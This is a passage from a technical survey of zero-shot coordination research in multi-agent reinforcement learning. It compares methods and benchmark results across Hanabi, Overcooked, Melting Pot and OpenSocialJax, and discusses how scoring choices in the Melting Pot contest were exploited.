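1. A policy π₀ plays at random. From its games, a neural network called a belief model learns to guess a player's own hand from what that player has seen. Random hints reveal no intentions, so the model can learn only from their literal content and from counting the visible cards.
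2. A new policy, π₁, starts training. At each turn, the program draws a possible hand from the belief model and sets up an imaginary game in which the player holds it. It applies the player's move there, lets the partner reply using the current version of π₁, and uses the outcome to estimate how good the move was.
3. Once training ends, π₁ takes the place of π₀. A new belief model learns from its games, and the program trains the next policy, π₂, in the same way.

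The central quantity is Q(a | τ), the total reward a player can expect after making move a, given everything the player has seen and done so far, τ. The calculation assumes that everyone followed π₀ until now and will follow π₁ from now on. The new policy then chooses moves with probability

π₁(a | τ) = exp(Q(a | τ)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | τ)/T),

where the sum runs over all available moves a′, and a small temperature T makes the best move much more likely than the rest. This T is the one setting that, along with π₀, determines the method's single solution.

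The first trained policy, called level 1, has no conventions. More than 60% of the cards it played had a fully known colour and rank. For about another 28%, only the rank was known, and the researchers found on inspection that these cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

Conventions appear at level 2. A level-2 agent interprets hints as if they came from level-1 players. Those players tend to point out useful cards, so the agent can assume that a hinted card is probably useful. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner sees a reason against it. Each further level adds one more step of this reasoning. All runs start from the same random player, so they should arrive at the same conventions.

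The table compares the average scores of these methods in two-player Hanabi. The 12 agents in the first four rows differ in network design as well as seed. Each of the other rows comes from five runs that differ only in seed, so the two groups of scores are not strictly comparable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
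| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Other-Play with card prediction, newer network | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| K-level reasoning, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 |
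| K-level reasoning, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 |
| K-level reasoning, all levels together, plus a best response | 23.40 | 23.29 |

By level 4, off-belief learning almost matches Other-Play in self-play and beats it by two points in cross-play. The cross-play difference is larger in three-player games, where level 4 scores 23.02 and Other-Play scores 17.36.

The guarantee of a single solution holds only approximately. The gap between self-play and cross-play grows at each level, from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4. Hu and colleagues also saw runs diverge at higher levels when they used the method in Cat and Dog. They attribute this to situations that rarely occur in training, where small errors at one level carry over into the next and grow.

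K-level reasoning also starts from a random player, but each level learns the best response to the level below. A level-1 agent is therefore trained for a partner that always plays at random. Two copies of it score only about 4 points together, compared with almost 21 for level 1 of off-belief learning. Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning in 2020 without success. Cui, Hu and colleagues got much better results in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) by training all the levels at the same time instead of one after another. They gained another point by training one more agent to play well with all the levels.

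Cui and colleagues found that brittle policies are a problem in Hanabi too. When levels were trained one at a time, a level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent from its own run, but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. The share of games in which the team lost all its lives rose from 0.4% to about 20%, though this figure varied widely between runs. In over 90% of those games, the agent had estimated that its last, fatal play would gain points and that the safe alternatives would lose them. Cui and colleagues interpret such senseless estimates as a sign that the agent was in an unfamiliar situation.

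When all the levels train together, each agent's partner keeps changing, so the agent experiences a wider range of situations. Agents trained this way lost only 0.6% of games with partners from other runs. But Cui and colleagues point out that a changing partner is also harder to interpret, which pushes the agent to rely on the literal content of hints. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement comes from broader experience and how much from weaker conventions.

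### Overcooked: training from unfamiliar states

Gessler and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in Overcooked. While playing with agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, they had noticed odd failures even in Cramped Room, the simplest layout. For example, if a person left plates on several counters, an agent might stand still in a corner or keep picking up an onion and putting it down, even though it could have made a soup using skills it already had.

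The researchers trained two groups of ten agents on each of the five original layouts. The first group trained in ordinary self-play. The second used what Gessler and colleagues call state augmentation:

1. All pairings of the ten agents play a number of games.
2. The program saves every tenth state from these games in a common pool. A state records where the cooks are, what they carry, and what is in the pots and on the counters.
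3. Each agent continues to train with copies of itself, but every game starts from a state drawn at random from the pool.
4. The program empties the pool and repeats the process, for ten rounds in all.

Both groups trained for the same total number of steps. No two agents in either group trained together, so pairs had no chance to agree on a convention. The table gives average scores over 500 games per pairing.

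| Layout | Ordinary, self-play | Ordinary, cross-play | Augmented, self-play | Augmented, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two layouts, ordinary self-play was already enough for independently trained agents to work well together. Gessler and colleagues suggest that these kitchens allow few high-scoring strategies, so partners rarely encounter unfamiliar behaviour. In the other three layouts, some pairs of independently trained ordinary agents did as well as agents paired with their own copies, while others hardly delivered a soup. State augmentation removed all these failures and, in Forced Coordination, almost closed the gap between independently trained pairs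 and agents paired with their own copies.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. There is strong evidence that poor coverage is a major cause, since changing only the starting states more than doubled the cross-play score in two layouts. The rest of the conclusion is less secure, because gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remain.

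Part of the gap in Coordination Ring may reflect uneven skill. About half of the augmented agents scored much as before with their own copies, but some found a better strategy worth around 300 points. If five agents scored 215 and five scored 323, their average would match the reported 269. If every mixed pair then scored what its weaker member scores in self-play, the cross-play average would be 239. The actual figure is 198. By this rough estimate, uneven skill accounts for 30 points of the 71-point gap. The other 41 may come from incompatible habits, such as going round the ring in opposite directions, or from states that even the augmented agents had not seen. Unseen states are an especially plausible explanation for Counter Circuit, a larger kitchen with more possible states.

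The starting states also came from the same agents that later served as test partners. Each agent had therefore practised in situations that the other nine tend to create, which a designer preparing for real strangers could not collect. The saved states might also have passed on habits. If most of the ten cooks go clockwise, most of the saved states will show cooks spaced out and facing that way, and an agent that starts from them may find it easier to go clockwise too. A stricter test would train two separate groups of ten and pair agents across the groups. The experiment convincingly explains why ordinary agents fail, but its cross-play scores may overstate how well the augmented agents would do with strangers.

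A high cross-play score in Overcooked is therefore weak evidence that agents can settle on conventions. A low score still shows a weakness, because an agent that freezes when someone moves a plate is a poor partner in any layout.

### OvercookedV2: when wider experience is not enough

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to require coordination that broad experience alone cannot provide. Each cook sees only the area within a set distance. There are several ingredients, and the program picks a random recipe of three at the start of each game. A block in the kitchen displays the recipe, but only to a cook who is close enough. A correct delivery still earns 20 points, and a wrong one can lose 20. The cooks may also start in random places, which makes it harder to succeed with a memorised routine.

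The new kitchens include three families of layouts, each with a simple and a more complex version. In all three, one cook knows the recipe and the other has to learn it.

The Grounded Coordination layouts resemble Cat and Dog. The cook that knows the recipe can give up a few points to press a button that shows it to the partner, or rely on a code that a partner trained separately will not know.

The Test-Time Protocol Formation layouts have no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so two strangers could try a signal, see whether it worked, and build a code during the game. A policy that always sends and reads signals the same way cannot do this.

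The Demo Cook layouts have no button and give no feedback. The informed cook can start cooking, and the partner can work out the recipe from the ingredients that go into the pot.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and gave them memory, which these layouts require. For Other-Play, they randomly swapped the names of the two recipe ingredients for each cook. Most self-play scores were between 120 and 195. The table gives the cross-play scores.

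| Layout | Ordinary self-play training | State augmentation | Other-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 47 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 |

Most of the scores in the first four rows are below 0, which is what two cooks would score if they never served anything. Recordings of the games show self-play agents using codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, these agents stop working or keep delivering the wrong soup. State augmentation barely helps here, as the theory predicts.

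Other-Play improved on ordinary self-play in all six layouts, but mostly by reducing losses. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play partners saved at various stages of training, was the only method with a positive average in every layout, but its cross-play scores never exceeded 46 and it was also weak in self-play. Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to discover the button in the Grounded Coordination layouts, but did not include it in the comparison.

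In Demo Cook Simple, state augmentation raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, far more than Other-Play did. This is surprising because the layout is meant to test how agents interpret each other's actions. A likely explanation is that the signal is not arbitrary, since any cook has to put the right ingredients into the pot to make the right soup. The ingredients therefore reveal the recipe, much like the light bulbs in the Button Game. The partner then mainly needs to recognise the situation, which it can learn from wider experience. Hidden information alone does not make coordination hard if ordinary useful actions reveal it.

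Other researchers have used this layout to test how agents read a partner's behaviour. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) combines Other-Play with information about what the partner is attending to. An agent receives this information only for the part of the kitchen it can see, so that the partner's attention does not reveal the hidden recipe. The information is therefore available only some of the time as the cooks move around.

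### Creating varied partners by blocking states

Gessler and colleagues took the starting states in their experiment from future test partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents State-Blocked Coordination, a method that broadens an agent's experience without any contact with other training runs.

The method makes practice partners take detours. The program picks a state from earlier games and penalises the partner for getting close to it. If the state has a cook standing in a certain corridor, for example, the partner may learn to take another route. With one blocked state, the partner's reward at each step is

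R − α / (d + ε),

where R is the normal reward, d is the distance between the new state and the blocked one, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The main agent still earns the normal reward and does not know which state is blocked. It plays about half its games with these partners and the rest with copies of itself.

Some states are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate, and blocking them only produces incompetent partners. The program therefore estimates how much reward the team would lose if it blocked a given state, and blocks states with larger estimated losses less often as training goes on.

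Kang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. State-Blocked Coordination had the highest cross-play score in four of the five original Overcooked layouts and came within six points of the best in the fifth, Asymmetric Advantages. In Coordination Ring, it scored 333 in self-play and 316 in cross-play, while ordinary self-play agents scored 287 and 41. In Counter Circuit, its cross-play score was 168, compared with 32 for ordinary self-play and 107 for the best rival. Removing the blocked partners from training lowered State-Blocked Coordination's score in Counter Circuit to 38, and removing the copies of the agent itself lowered it to 69.

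These results also show that the SP-XP gap can be misleading. In Counter Circuit, one competing method that encourages variety in a population of partners scores 87 in self-play and 83 in cross-play, a gap of only 4 points. State-Blocked Coordination has a gap of 78 points, but its cross-play score is twice as high.

Some of the new method's lead may come from tuning. Kang and colleagues compared results for different values of its two main settings, then chose the values separately for each layout. They also tested cross-environment cooperation, which varies the kitchens instead of the partners, but trained it once for all five layouts.

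The scores are not comparable with those of Gessler and colleagues. In Forced Coordination, ordinary self-play agents averaged 10 points in cross-play in Kang and colleagues' experiment and 138 in Gessler and colleagues', although both teams used the same software package and the same type of learning algorithm. One difference is that Kang and colleagues' agents had a memory, which could make it easier to learn a long fixed routine that ignores the partner, but neither team tested this explanation. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores depends on how researchers train their agents as well as on the game.

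Kang and colleagues also tested the methods in Multi-Destination Spread, a game in which four agents start at the centre of a 5 by 5 grid with four goals around it. At each step, the team earns 10 points for covering all four goals, 5 for three, 2 for two and 1 for one. If agents try to enter the same square, they return to their previous positions. A game lasts up to 100 steps, and every agent sees the whole grid.

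| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 990 | 77 |
| Best of four other rivals | 987 | 236 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 982 | 957 |

The other three rivals scored between 128 and 146 in cross-play. A score of 77 is less than a team would earn by covering one goal for the whole game.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, all about equally good, and each training run can settle on a different one. Full visibility does not make coordination easy here. An agent that finds its goal taken could see which one is free and go there, but most training methods never taught agents to do this. Overcooked seems easier for independently trained agents partly because its kitchens have fewer good plans to choose from. Training with varied partners was enough to solve the problem in Multi-Destination Spread, where agents can see a clash and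 correct it, but it may not be enough in Hanabi, where a player often cannot tell that it has misread a hint until the team has lost a life.

### Whether runs of one program can stand in for strangers

These experiments still mostly pair agents from separate runs of the same training method. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, for example, pairs agents that share a training method and network design but have different seeds. In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues justify this kind of pairing, called cross-play, as an easy first test because agents that cannot work with others trained by the same method are unlikely to work with anyone else. A high score, however, may be only weak evidence that agents can work with other kinds of partners.

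In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise using one method to produce both the training partners and the test partners, because the two groups may behave alike and make the test too easy. They also object to average scores, because a low score may reflect a weak partner. Suppose an agent earns 50 of a possible 60 points with a clumsy partner and 100 of a possible 200 with a skilled one. Relative to what was possible, it did better with the clumsy partner, despite the lower score. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each score with that of an agent trained specifically for the same partner. To obtain more varied partners, they reward agents for particular behaviours and then select a set that calls for different responses.

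Wolski and colleagues address a narrower question by comparing 22 versions of one Other-Play program. The versions differed in details that a written description might leave open, such as the type of network, the number of layers, the initial weights, and how the learning rate changes over time. They trained each version with eight seeds, which produced 176 agents. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

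The 95% confidence intervals run from 4.61 to 5.17 for partners from the same version and from 4.75 to 4.94 for partners from other versions, so there could still be a difference of a few tenths of a point. The finding applies only to versions that did well enough in self-play, because the researchers discarded the 11 of 22 that scored too low. They say the result could be different for off-belief learning.

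Evidence from Hanabi suggests that network design can matter more for ordinary self-play. The 12 SAD agents with four different designs averaged 2.52 points in cross-play. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues used a published self-play agent that averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because they had picked this agent for its high cross-play score. Still, the gap is a reason not to extend Wolski and colleagues' result to methods that do nothing to discourage arbitrary codes.

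A small change in rewards can also lead to a different convention. In the off-belief learning experiments, Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents consistently learned to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. The researchers then trained an agent called Color Bot, which received an extra reward for colour hints early in training and learned to use those instead. Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 points with each other but only 4.05 with Color Bot. Level-4 agents from off-belief learning averaged 23.76 with each other and 21.78 with Color Bot, but only 14.46 with an ordinary Other-Play agent.

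## Evaluation against unfamiliar populations in Melting Pot

In the Overcooked and Hanabi experiments, the unfamiliar players were mostly other runs of the same algorithm, and every partner shared the tested agent's goal. Melting Pot's designers build the unfamiliar players to behave in particular ways. Some help unconditionally, some take advantage of anyone who cooperates, and some cooperate only as long as others do.

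### From training to a score

A Melting Pot score is meant to measure a training method, through the population of agents that the method produces. Leibo and colleagues set out the procedure in the first release:

1. Researchers train a population of agents on a substrate. They may use any method, and may even show the agents one another's observations and rewards during training.
2. They freeze the agents. An agent can still remember what has happened so far in a game, but it no longer learns from one game to the next.
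3. For each scenario, a program fills some seats with agents drawn at random from this focal population and the other seats with background players.
4. The group plays repeatedly, and the program averages the rewards of the focal players.

This average is the focal per-capita return, and the background players' rewards do not count towards it.

Melting Pot tests focal players both as the majority and as the minority, because a developer may not know which they will be once deployed. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, background players are the majority, and the focal players often need to recognise and follow local customs. In the substrate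 Allelopathic Harvest, for example, berries ripen faster when most of the bushes have the same colour. One scenario places four focal players who prefer red berries among twelve background players who plant green, and the four do best by accepting green.

The designers build a background player by deciding what it should do, rewarding it for doing that in training, and watching it in 10 to 30 games to check that it behaves as intended. For more complicated behaviour, they train several simple skills and join them with a short script. One such player in Clean Up starts cleaning the river whenever at least two others are cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues place it among six focal players, who get its help only if some of them leave the orchard to clean.

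### A scenario with numbers

For example, researchers could test three populations in the Clean Up scenario with four focal players and three background players who never clean. Population A never cleans. Population B takes turns cleaning and lets everybody eat. Population C also takes turns, but uses its beams to keep the three background players out of the orchard. The apple counts below are invented.

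| Population | Apples of the four focal players | Focal per-capita return | Background per-capita return | Apples for all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 6 | 6 | 42 |
| B | 25, 23, 21, 19 | 22 | 40 | 208 |
| C | 44, 42, 38, 36 | 40 | 5 | 175 |

Returns vary widely between scenarios, so the researchers rescale them before averaging:

normalised score = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return),

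where the worst and best returns are those of the weakest and strongest agents in the comparison. If these are 2 and 42 apples, population A scores (6 − 2) / 40 = 0.1, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.95. Population C wins easily, although the seven players together collect 33 fewer apples than they do with B.

The order changes in the scenario with four altruists who always clean, because the members of A can spend all their time eating while those of B waste time at the river. A population therefore needs to do well across many scenarios to get a high average.

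The two reference points usually come from an agent that moves at random and an "exploiter", which trains directly on the test scenario to maximise its own reward. But the exploiter is not always a good upper limit. In the real version of the scenario with three free riders, Agapiou and colleagues found that it did no better than the random agent. Leibo and colleagues had earlier seen exploiters fail in Clean Up and blamed their selfishness, since the game requires some players to clean. When the exploiter fails, a normalised score near 1 can mean only that an agent outperformed weak reference agents.

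The lower limit can also mislead. In the two-player substrate Coins, a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin and loses 2 points whenever the other player picks up a coin of the first player's colour. The random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked strong by comparison, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the games and saw that none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate.

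### Agents rewarded for the group's return

For the first release, Leibo and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning algorithms. A3C was a standard method, V-MPO was then among the best on single-agent tests, and OPRE was designed for games with several agents. They trained a selfish version of each, which received its own reward, and a prosocial version, which received the group's average reward. V-MPO had the highest average score, but the three did about equally well in mixed-motive games.

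The prosocial agents scored lower overall than the selfish ones. When everyone receives the same reward, an agent has trouble telling whether its own actions earned it, and some agents learn to leave the work to others. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random, presumably because a cleaner that shares in the group's reward gains from every apple that others eat.

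Strangers exploited the prosocial agents in two other substrates, one based on Stag Hunt and the other on Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well as their selfish counterparts during training, but their test scores were closer to random. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate and had no defence against players who defect. As with the brittle policies in Overcooked, success with familiar partners did not reveal the agents' lack of experience, in this case with being exploited.

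Some of these findings changed when Agapiou and colleagues ran new baselines for the second release. A3C, improved and renamed ACB, moved from last place to first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. The researchers' main explanation is that they added a component that keeps rewards of very different sizes on a common scale. V-MPO had already used this component in the first comparison. They warn against treating the ranking as definitive because they did not tune the algorithms carefully.

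Prosocial agents again did worse overall but had an advantage in Clean Up. This time they also performed best in substrates based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and in two versions of Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only if players leave some on the trees. The Stag Hunt result is the opposite of the earlier one, so the earlier result does not establish that prosocial training generally makes agents exploitable in Stag Hunt. The cause of the reversal is unclear because both the agents and the test scenarios had changed.

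Leibo and colleagues also measured the background players' returns in the first release, leaving out scenarios in which focal players were the majority. On average, background players earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones, except in the cooking and chemistry substrates, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task. Focal return measures how well agents do for themselves among strangers. The prosocial agents scored lower on it, so agents with lower focal returns can still leave the strangers better off.

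The first release also included a test with no background players, in which copies of a single agent take every player's place. This test reveals which agents depend on others to do a particular job. In Metabolic Cycles, a substrate where players carry molecules to keep two food-producing reactions running, OPRE did well in training and in the other tests but poorly in this one. Some of its agents had specialised, and a group of copies of one specialist could not keep both reactions going.

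### The 2023 contest

A public contest gave researchers a strong incentive to find out what the focal score rewards. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that it attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. The organisers were looking for "cooperative intelligence", which they defined as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of other agents. They chose four substrates:

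- *Clean Up*, with seven players.
- *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena*, in which eight players collect items that stand for cooperating or defecting before they interact in pairs.
- *Allelopathic Harvest*, in which sixteen players with different favourite berries decide what to plant.
- *Territory: Rooms*, in which nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards from the walls they claim. They can also break into other rooms and permanently eliminate the players there.

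Teams first developed their agents using 22 public scenarios, and 73 teams submitted entries at this stage. The organisers then created 51 hidden scenarios. For ten days, teams could see their scores on 12 of these and revise their agents, so the final test was not entirely new to them. Then 23 teams selected up to three entries each, and the organisers ran every entry on all 51 scenarios. They ranked the teams by normalised focal per-capita return, scaled so that the best baseline from the second release of Melting Pot scored 1. Eight teams scored above 1.

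The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training its agents, and improved the rules by watching games. In Clean Up, its agents walk to the west wall and line up. At time step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others go to pick apples. A cleaner leaves the river if it has seen no pollution for 20 steps, or if enough other players are in the water, and returns when the apples run out.

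The agents in the line also learn to recognise their own teammates. In Territory: Rooms, the winning agents open with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They treat any neighbour that does not perform the same sequence as a background player, and they try to eliminate background players within reach. Arbitrary codes of this kind make Hanabi agents fail with partners from other training runs. In Melting Pot, such a code helps because all the focal players in a game come from the same entry. In a Clean Up scenario with six focal players and one stranger, for example, five of each focal player's six companions use the same code.

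Other teams noticed the same opportunity. One team that used reinforcement learning believed the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the background players. It could not find a reliable way to distinguish the two groups using images, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone. Some of the eight teams that beat the baselines added rewards for useful behaviour such as cleaning, some trained agents on the group's combined reward, and some combined reinforcement learning with imitation.

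Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns. The problem was worst among the hand-written policies. In one recorded game of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents first eliminated the only background player and then shared the territory peacefully. Recognising teammates had milder results in a Clean Up game, where focal agents lined up to identify one another and one started cleaning so that the background players would join in. The focal agents then left the cleaning to the background players and ate apples.

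The top two teams also owed their places to strong results in a few substrates and did very badly in others. The winner's Prisoner's Dilemma agents, for example, were among the weaker ones. Chance does not explain the ranking, since the teams' confidence intervals overlapped very little and the order stayed the same when the organisers discarded the best and worst quarters of the results. But the focal score covered only the first half of the organisers' definition, the ability to achieve one's own goals.

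The organisers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not anticipated teams that wrote their agents' rules by hand. They recommend ranking teams separately in each substrate and adding measures of social welfare. They also suspect that the hidden scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

### Inferring abilities from the contest scores

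An average score does not show whether an entry did well in scenarios that call for cooperation or in the others. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two with a statistical model of the contest results. The contest organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios with up to 16 demands. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept the seven demands that went with lower scores: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, coping with time pressure, treating newcomers well, and playing as a visitor.

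For each entry, the model estimates an ability θ for every demand, from 0 to 1, and a single base chance ρ, which applies wherever a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario is a product of seven factors,

expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇,

where λ equals θ if the scenario makes that demand and ρ if it does not. Because the factors are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another.

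The winning entry had an estimated base chance of 0.837, an ability of 0.974 as a visitor and an ability of 0.416 for reciprocity. The model therefore expects these scores from it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Demands in the scenario | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None of the seven | 0.837⁷ | 0.29 |
| Playing as a visitor only | 0.837⁶ × 0.974 | 0.33 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.837⁶ × 0.416 | 0.14 |

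Adding a demand for reciprocity halves the winner's expected score. Several entries from lower-placed teams had estimates above 0.6 for reciprocity. Entries with high scores also tended to have a higher base chance, meaning they did especially well where the scenario made none of the seven demands. Small differences in base chance have a large effect in this model. With a base chance of 0.79 instead of 0.837, the expected score in the first row would be 0.19.

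Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries, including some trained agents as well as the hand-written winner, may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial behaviour. The finding supports the organisers' doubts about the ranking, but it is less reliable as a description of what each entry can do, because some demands appear in only a few scenarios and the model predicted several entries' scores poorly. The model also does not account for differences between substrates. The winner, for example, was weak in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where many background players retaliate against defectors, so its low estimate for reciprocity may partly reflect poor rules for that one game.

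The model also estimates ability from focal returns alone. The winning agents' estimate of 0.974 as visitors shows that they earned a lot when they were in the minority. They could have done so by fitting in with their hosts or by eating the hosts' apples. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to model the background players' returns too.

### The designers' case for focal return

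Melting Pot's designers anticipated the objection that agents can score well by harming other players. They wanted one clear measure that works across the whole suite. The total reward of all players would not work, because in a purely competitive substrate the players' rewards cancel out, and the total is zero however well anyone plays. For practical uses of trained agents, the designers recommend their secondary measures as well, since harm to the background players may indicate how the agents would affect people.

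This is a good reason to use focal return for comparing algorithms across the suite, but a weaker reason to use it alone in a contest about cooperation. The organisers deliberately chose scenarios in which agents could pursue their goals while promoting social welfare, so they could have scored both.

A second objection is that the result depends on which background players the designers choose. Their main answer is to provide a variety of scenarios. The second release has more than 250, and exploiting the background players is not the best strategy in all of them. In Coins, for example, a player scores highest by taking every coin if its partner always cooperates, but some partners respond to a single coin of the wrong colour by taking coins indiscriminately for the next 100 steps. With such a partner, a player scores highest by cooperating. The designers also published their process for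 building background players, so that others can add new ones and stronger learning methods can produce better ones.

Using varied background players makes the average score less dependent on any one of them, but it still depends on the designers, who decide how many scenarios reward helping, exploiting or punishing. A different mix could favour different agents. Scores for individual scenarios are therefore more informative about cooperation than an overall average, especially alongside the background players' returns.

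### Collaborative Cooking

Melting Pot's version of Overcooked differs from the original in several ways that affect the scores.

| | Overcooked | Collaborative Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| What a cook sees | The whole kitchen | An image of the 11 by 11 tiles around the cook, mostly in front |
| Players | 2 | 2, 6 or 9, depending on the map |
| Unfamiliar partners | Separate training runs, models of human play, people | A skilled cook, a less skilled one, or one that never moves |
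| Rewards for early steps such as filling a pot | Usual during training | Available, but off by default |
| Score | Points for the soups the team delivers | Average reward of the focal players, then rescaled |

The limited view probably matters least in the smallest kitchens. Leibo and colleagues classified the two cooking substrates in the first release as games of near-perfect information. But a cook sees only one row behind it, so it can lose track of a partner who is farther back.

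On the larger maps, cooks can also block each other. One map puts nine cooks in a room whose two halves are connected by a gap wide enough for only one cook. They can queue for the gap or pass ingredients across the counter beside it. In one scenario, a background player always carries everything through the gap itself, and the eight focal players do best to keep out of its way. The six-player map has a long, narrow corridor with small alcoves where a cook can step aside to let another pass.

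The background partners vary in skill. The less skilled cook is the same agent as the skilled one, saved earlier in training. In five of the seven kitchens, including Cramped Room and Counter Circuit, another scenario has a partner that stands still, so the focal players have to do all the work.

None of the baseline algorithms learned to cook. In the first release, no agent scored above random even with its training partners, and test scores in the second release were also close to random. Even exploiters, which trained directly on the test scenarios with a motionless partner, did no better than random in four of the five kitchens. In three of those four, a single focal cook has no helpful partner to coordinate with, so it must have failed to learn the recipe, a task that is very hard without rewards for early steps.

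In one scenario with a competent partner, the random agent beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of the way while they interfered, so a score can depend very little on the focal player's cooking. These baselines therefore provide almost no evidence about how well capable cooks coordinate with strangers. They cannot confirm or contradict the Overcooked findings on incompatible habits and unfamiliar states, because those findings come from agents that could already make soup.

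### OpenSocialJax: new rules in every episode

Melting Pot agents can practice without limit on a substrate before they meet strangers. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *OpenSocialJax* by changing the map and the hidden rules as well as the co-players. They built the environments OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest from Melting Pot's Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

Each episode has a new map and a new set of rules, which stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps. Between trials, the river or orchard returns to its starting state. Agents can use what they learned in one trial to do better in the next, but they have to discover the rules while working out whether the others will cooperate.

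In OpenCleanup, a player has to make a tool before it can clean the river. There are four basic tools, and the last two a player picked up form an ordered pair, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. Seven of them have a useful effect, such as clearing light green waste, and the others do nothing. The program assigns the seven effects to different pairs at random, which gives

16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600

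possible sets of rules. Dark waste also needs three treatments, two to lighten it and one to clear it, so players with different tools can divide the work.

OpenHarvest has apples of five colours, each with three stages of ripeness. Hidden rules determine how much an apple is worth at each stage and how quickly another grows in its place. For each colour, there are six ways to order the three values and six ways to order the three growth rates, so there are (6 × 6)⁵ = 60,466,176 possible rule sets. Apples may regrow most slowly when players pick them at their most valuable stage. As in Commons Harvest, a patch that the players strip bare never recovers.

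Changing the world in this way would disrupt the contest winner's script for Clean Up, which sends agents to a particular wall and relies on any player being able to clean at once. Agents trained on a single map could fail for the same reason, but Guo and colleagues report no results for agents trained by reinforcement learning. They describe training agents that adapt to the hidden rules as an open challenge. The language models they tested often earned more once they had discovered rules, but did not reliably keep cooperating. A player who knows how the river or the orchard works still has an incentive to leave the cleaning to others or to take the last apple.

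## Experiments with human partners

Almost all the partners described so far were programs. Programs are cheap to run and can play thousands of games, so researchers often use them to choose agents that will later work with people. Whether this works depends on which programs they use. Self-play scores are poor predictors of results with people in both Overcooked and Hanabi. Scores with a varied set of unfamiliar partners predicted those results well in one Overcooked study, but in Hanabi they barely predicted which partners people would like.

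### Overcooked: training with a model of human play

To test their prediction that agents trained only with other agents would do badly with people, Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of agent:

- *Self-play agents* trained with copies of themselves.
- *Population-trained agents* trained in groups of three. The program regularly replaced the weakest agent with a copy of the strongest and changed some of its training settings.
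- *Human-aware agents* trained with a model of human play.

To build the model, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing online and trained a neural network to predict a player's next move from the state of the kitchen, a technique called behaviour cloning. They had only 12 to 17 usable games per layout, which they split into two sets. They trained a separate model on each set, using one as the practice partner and the other as the human proxy, which stood in for a person in tests.

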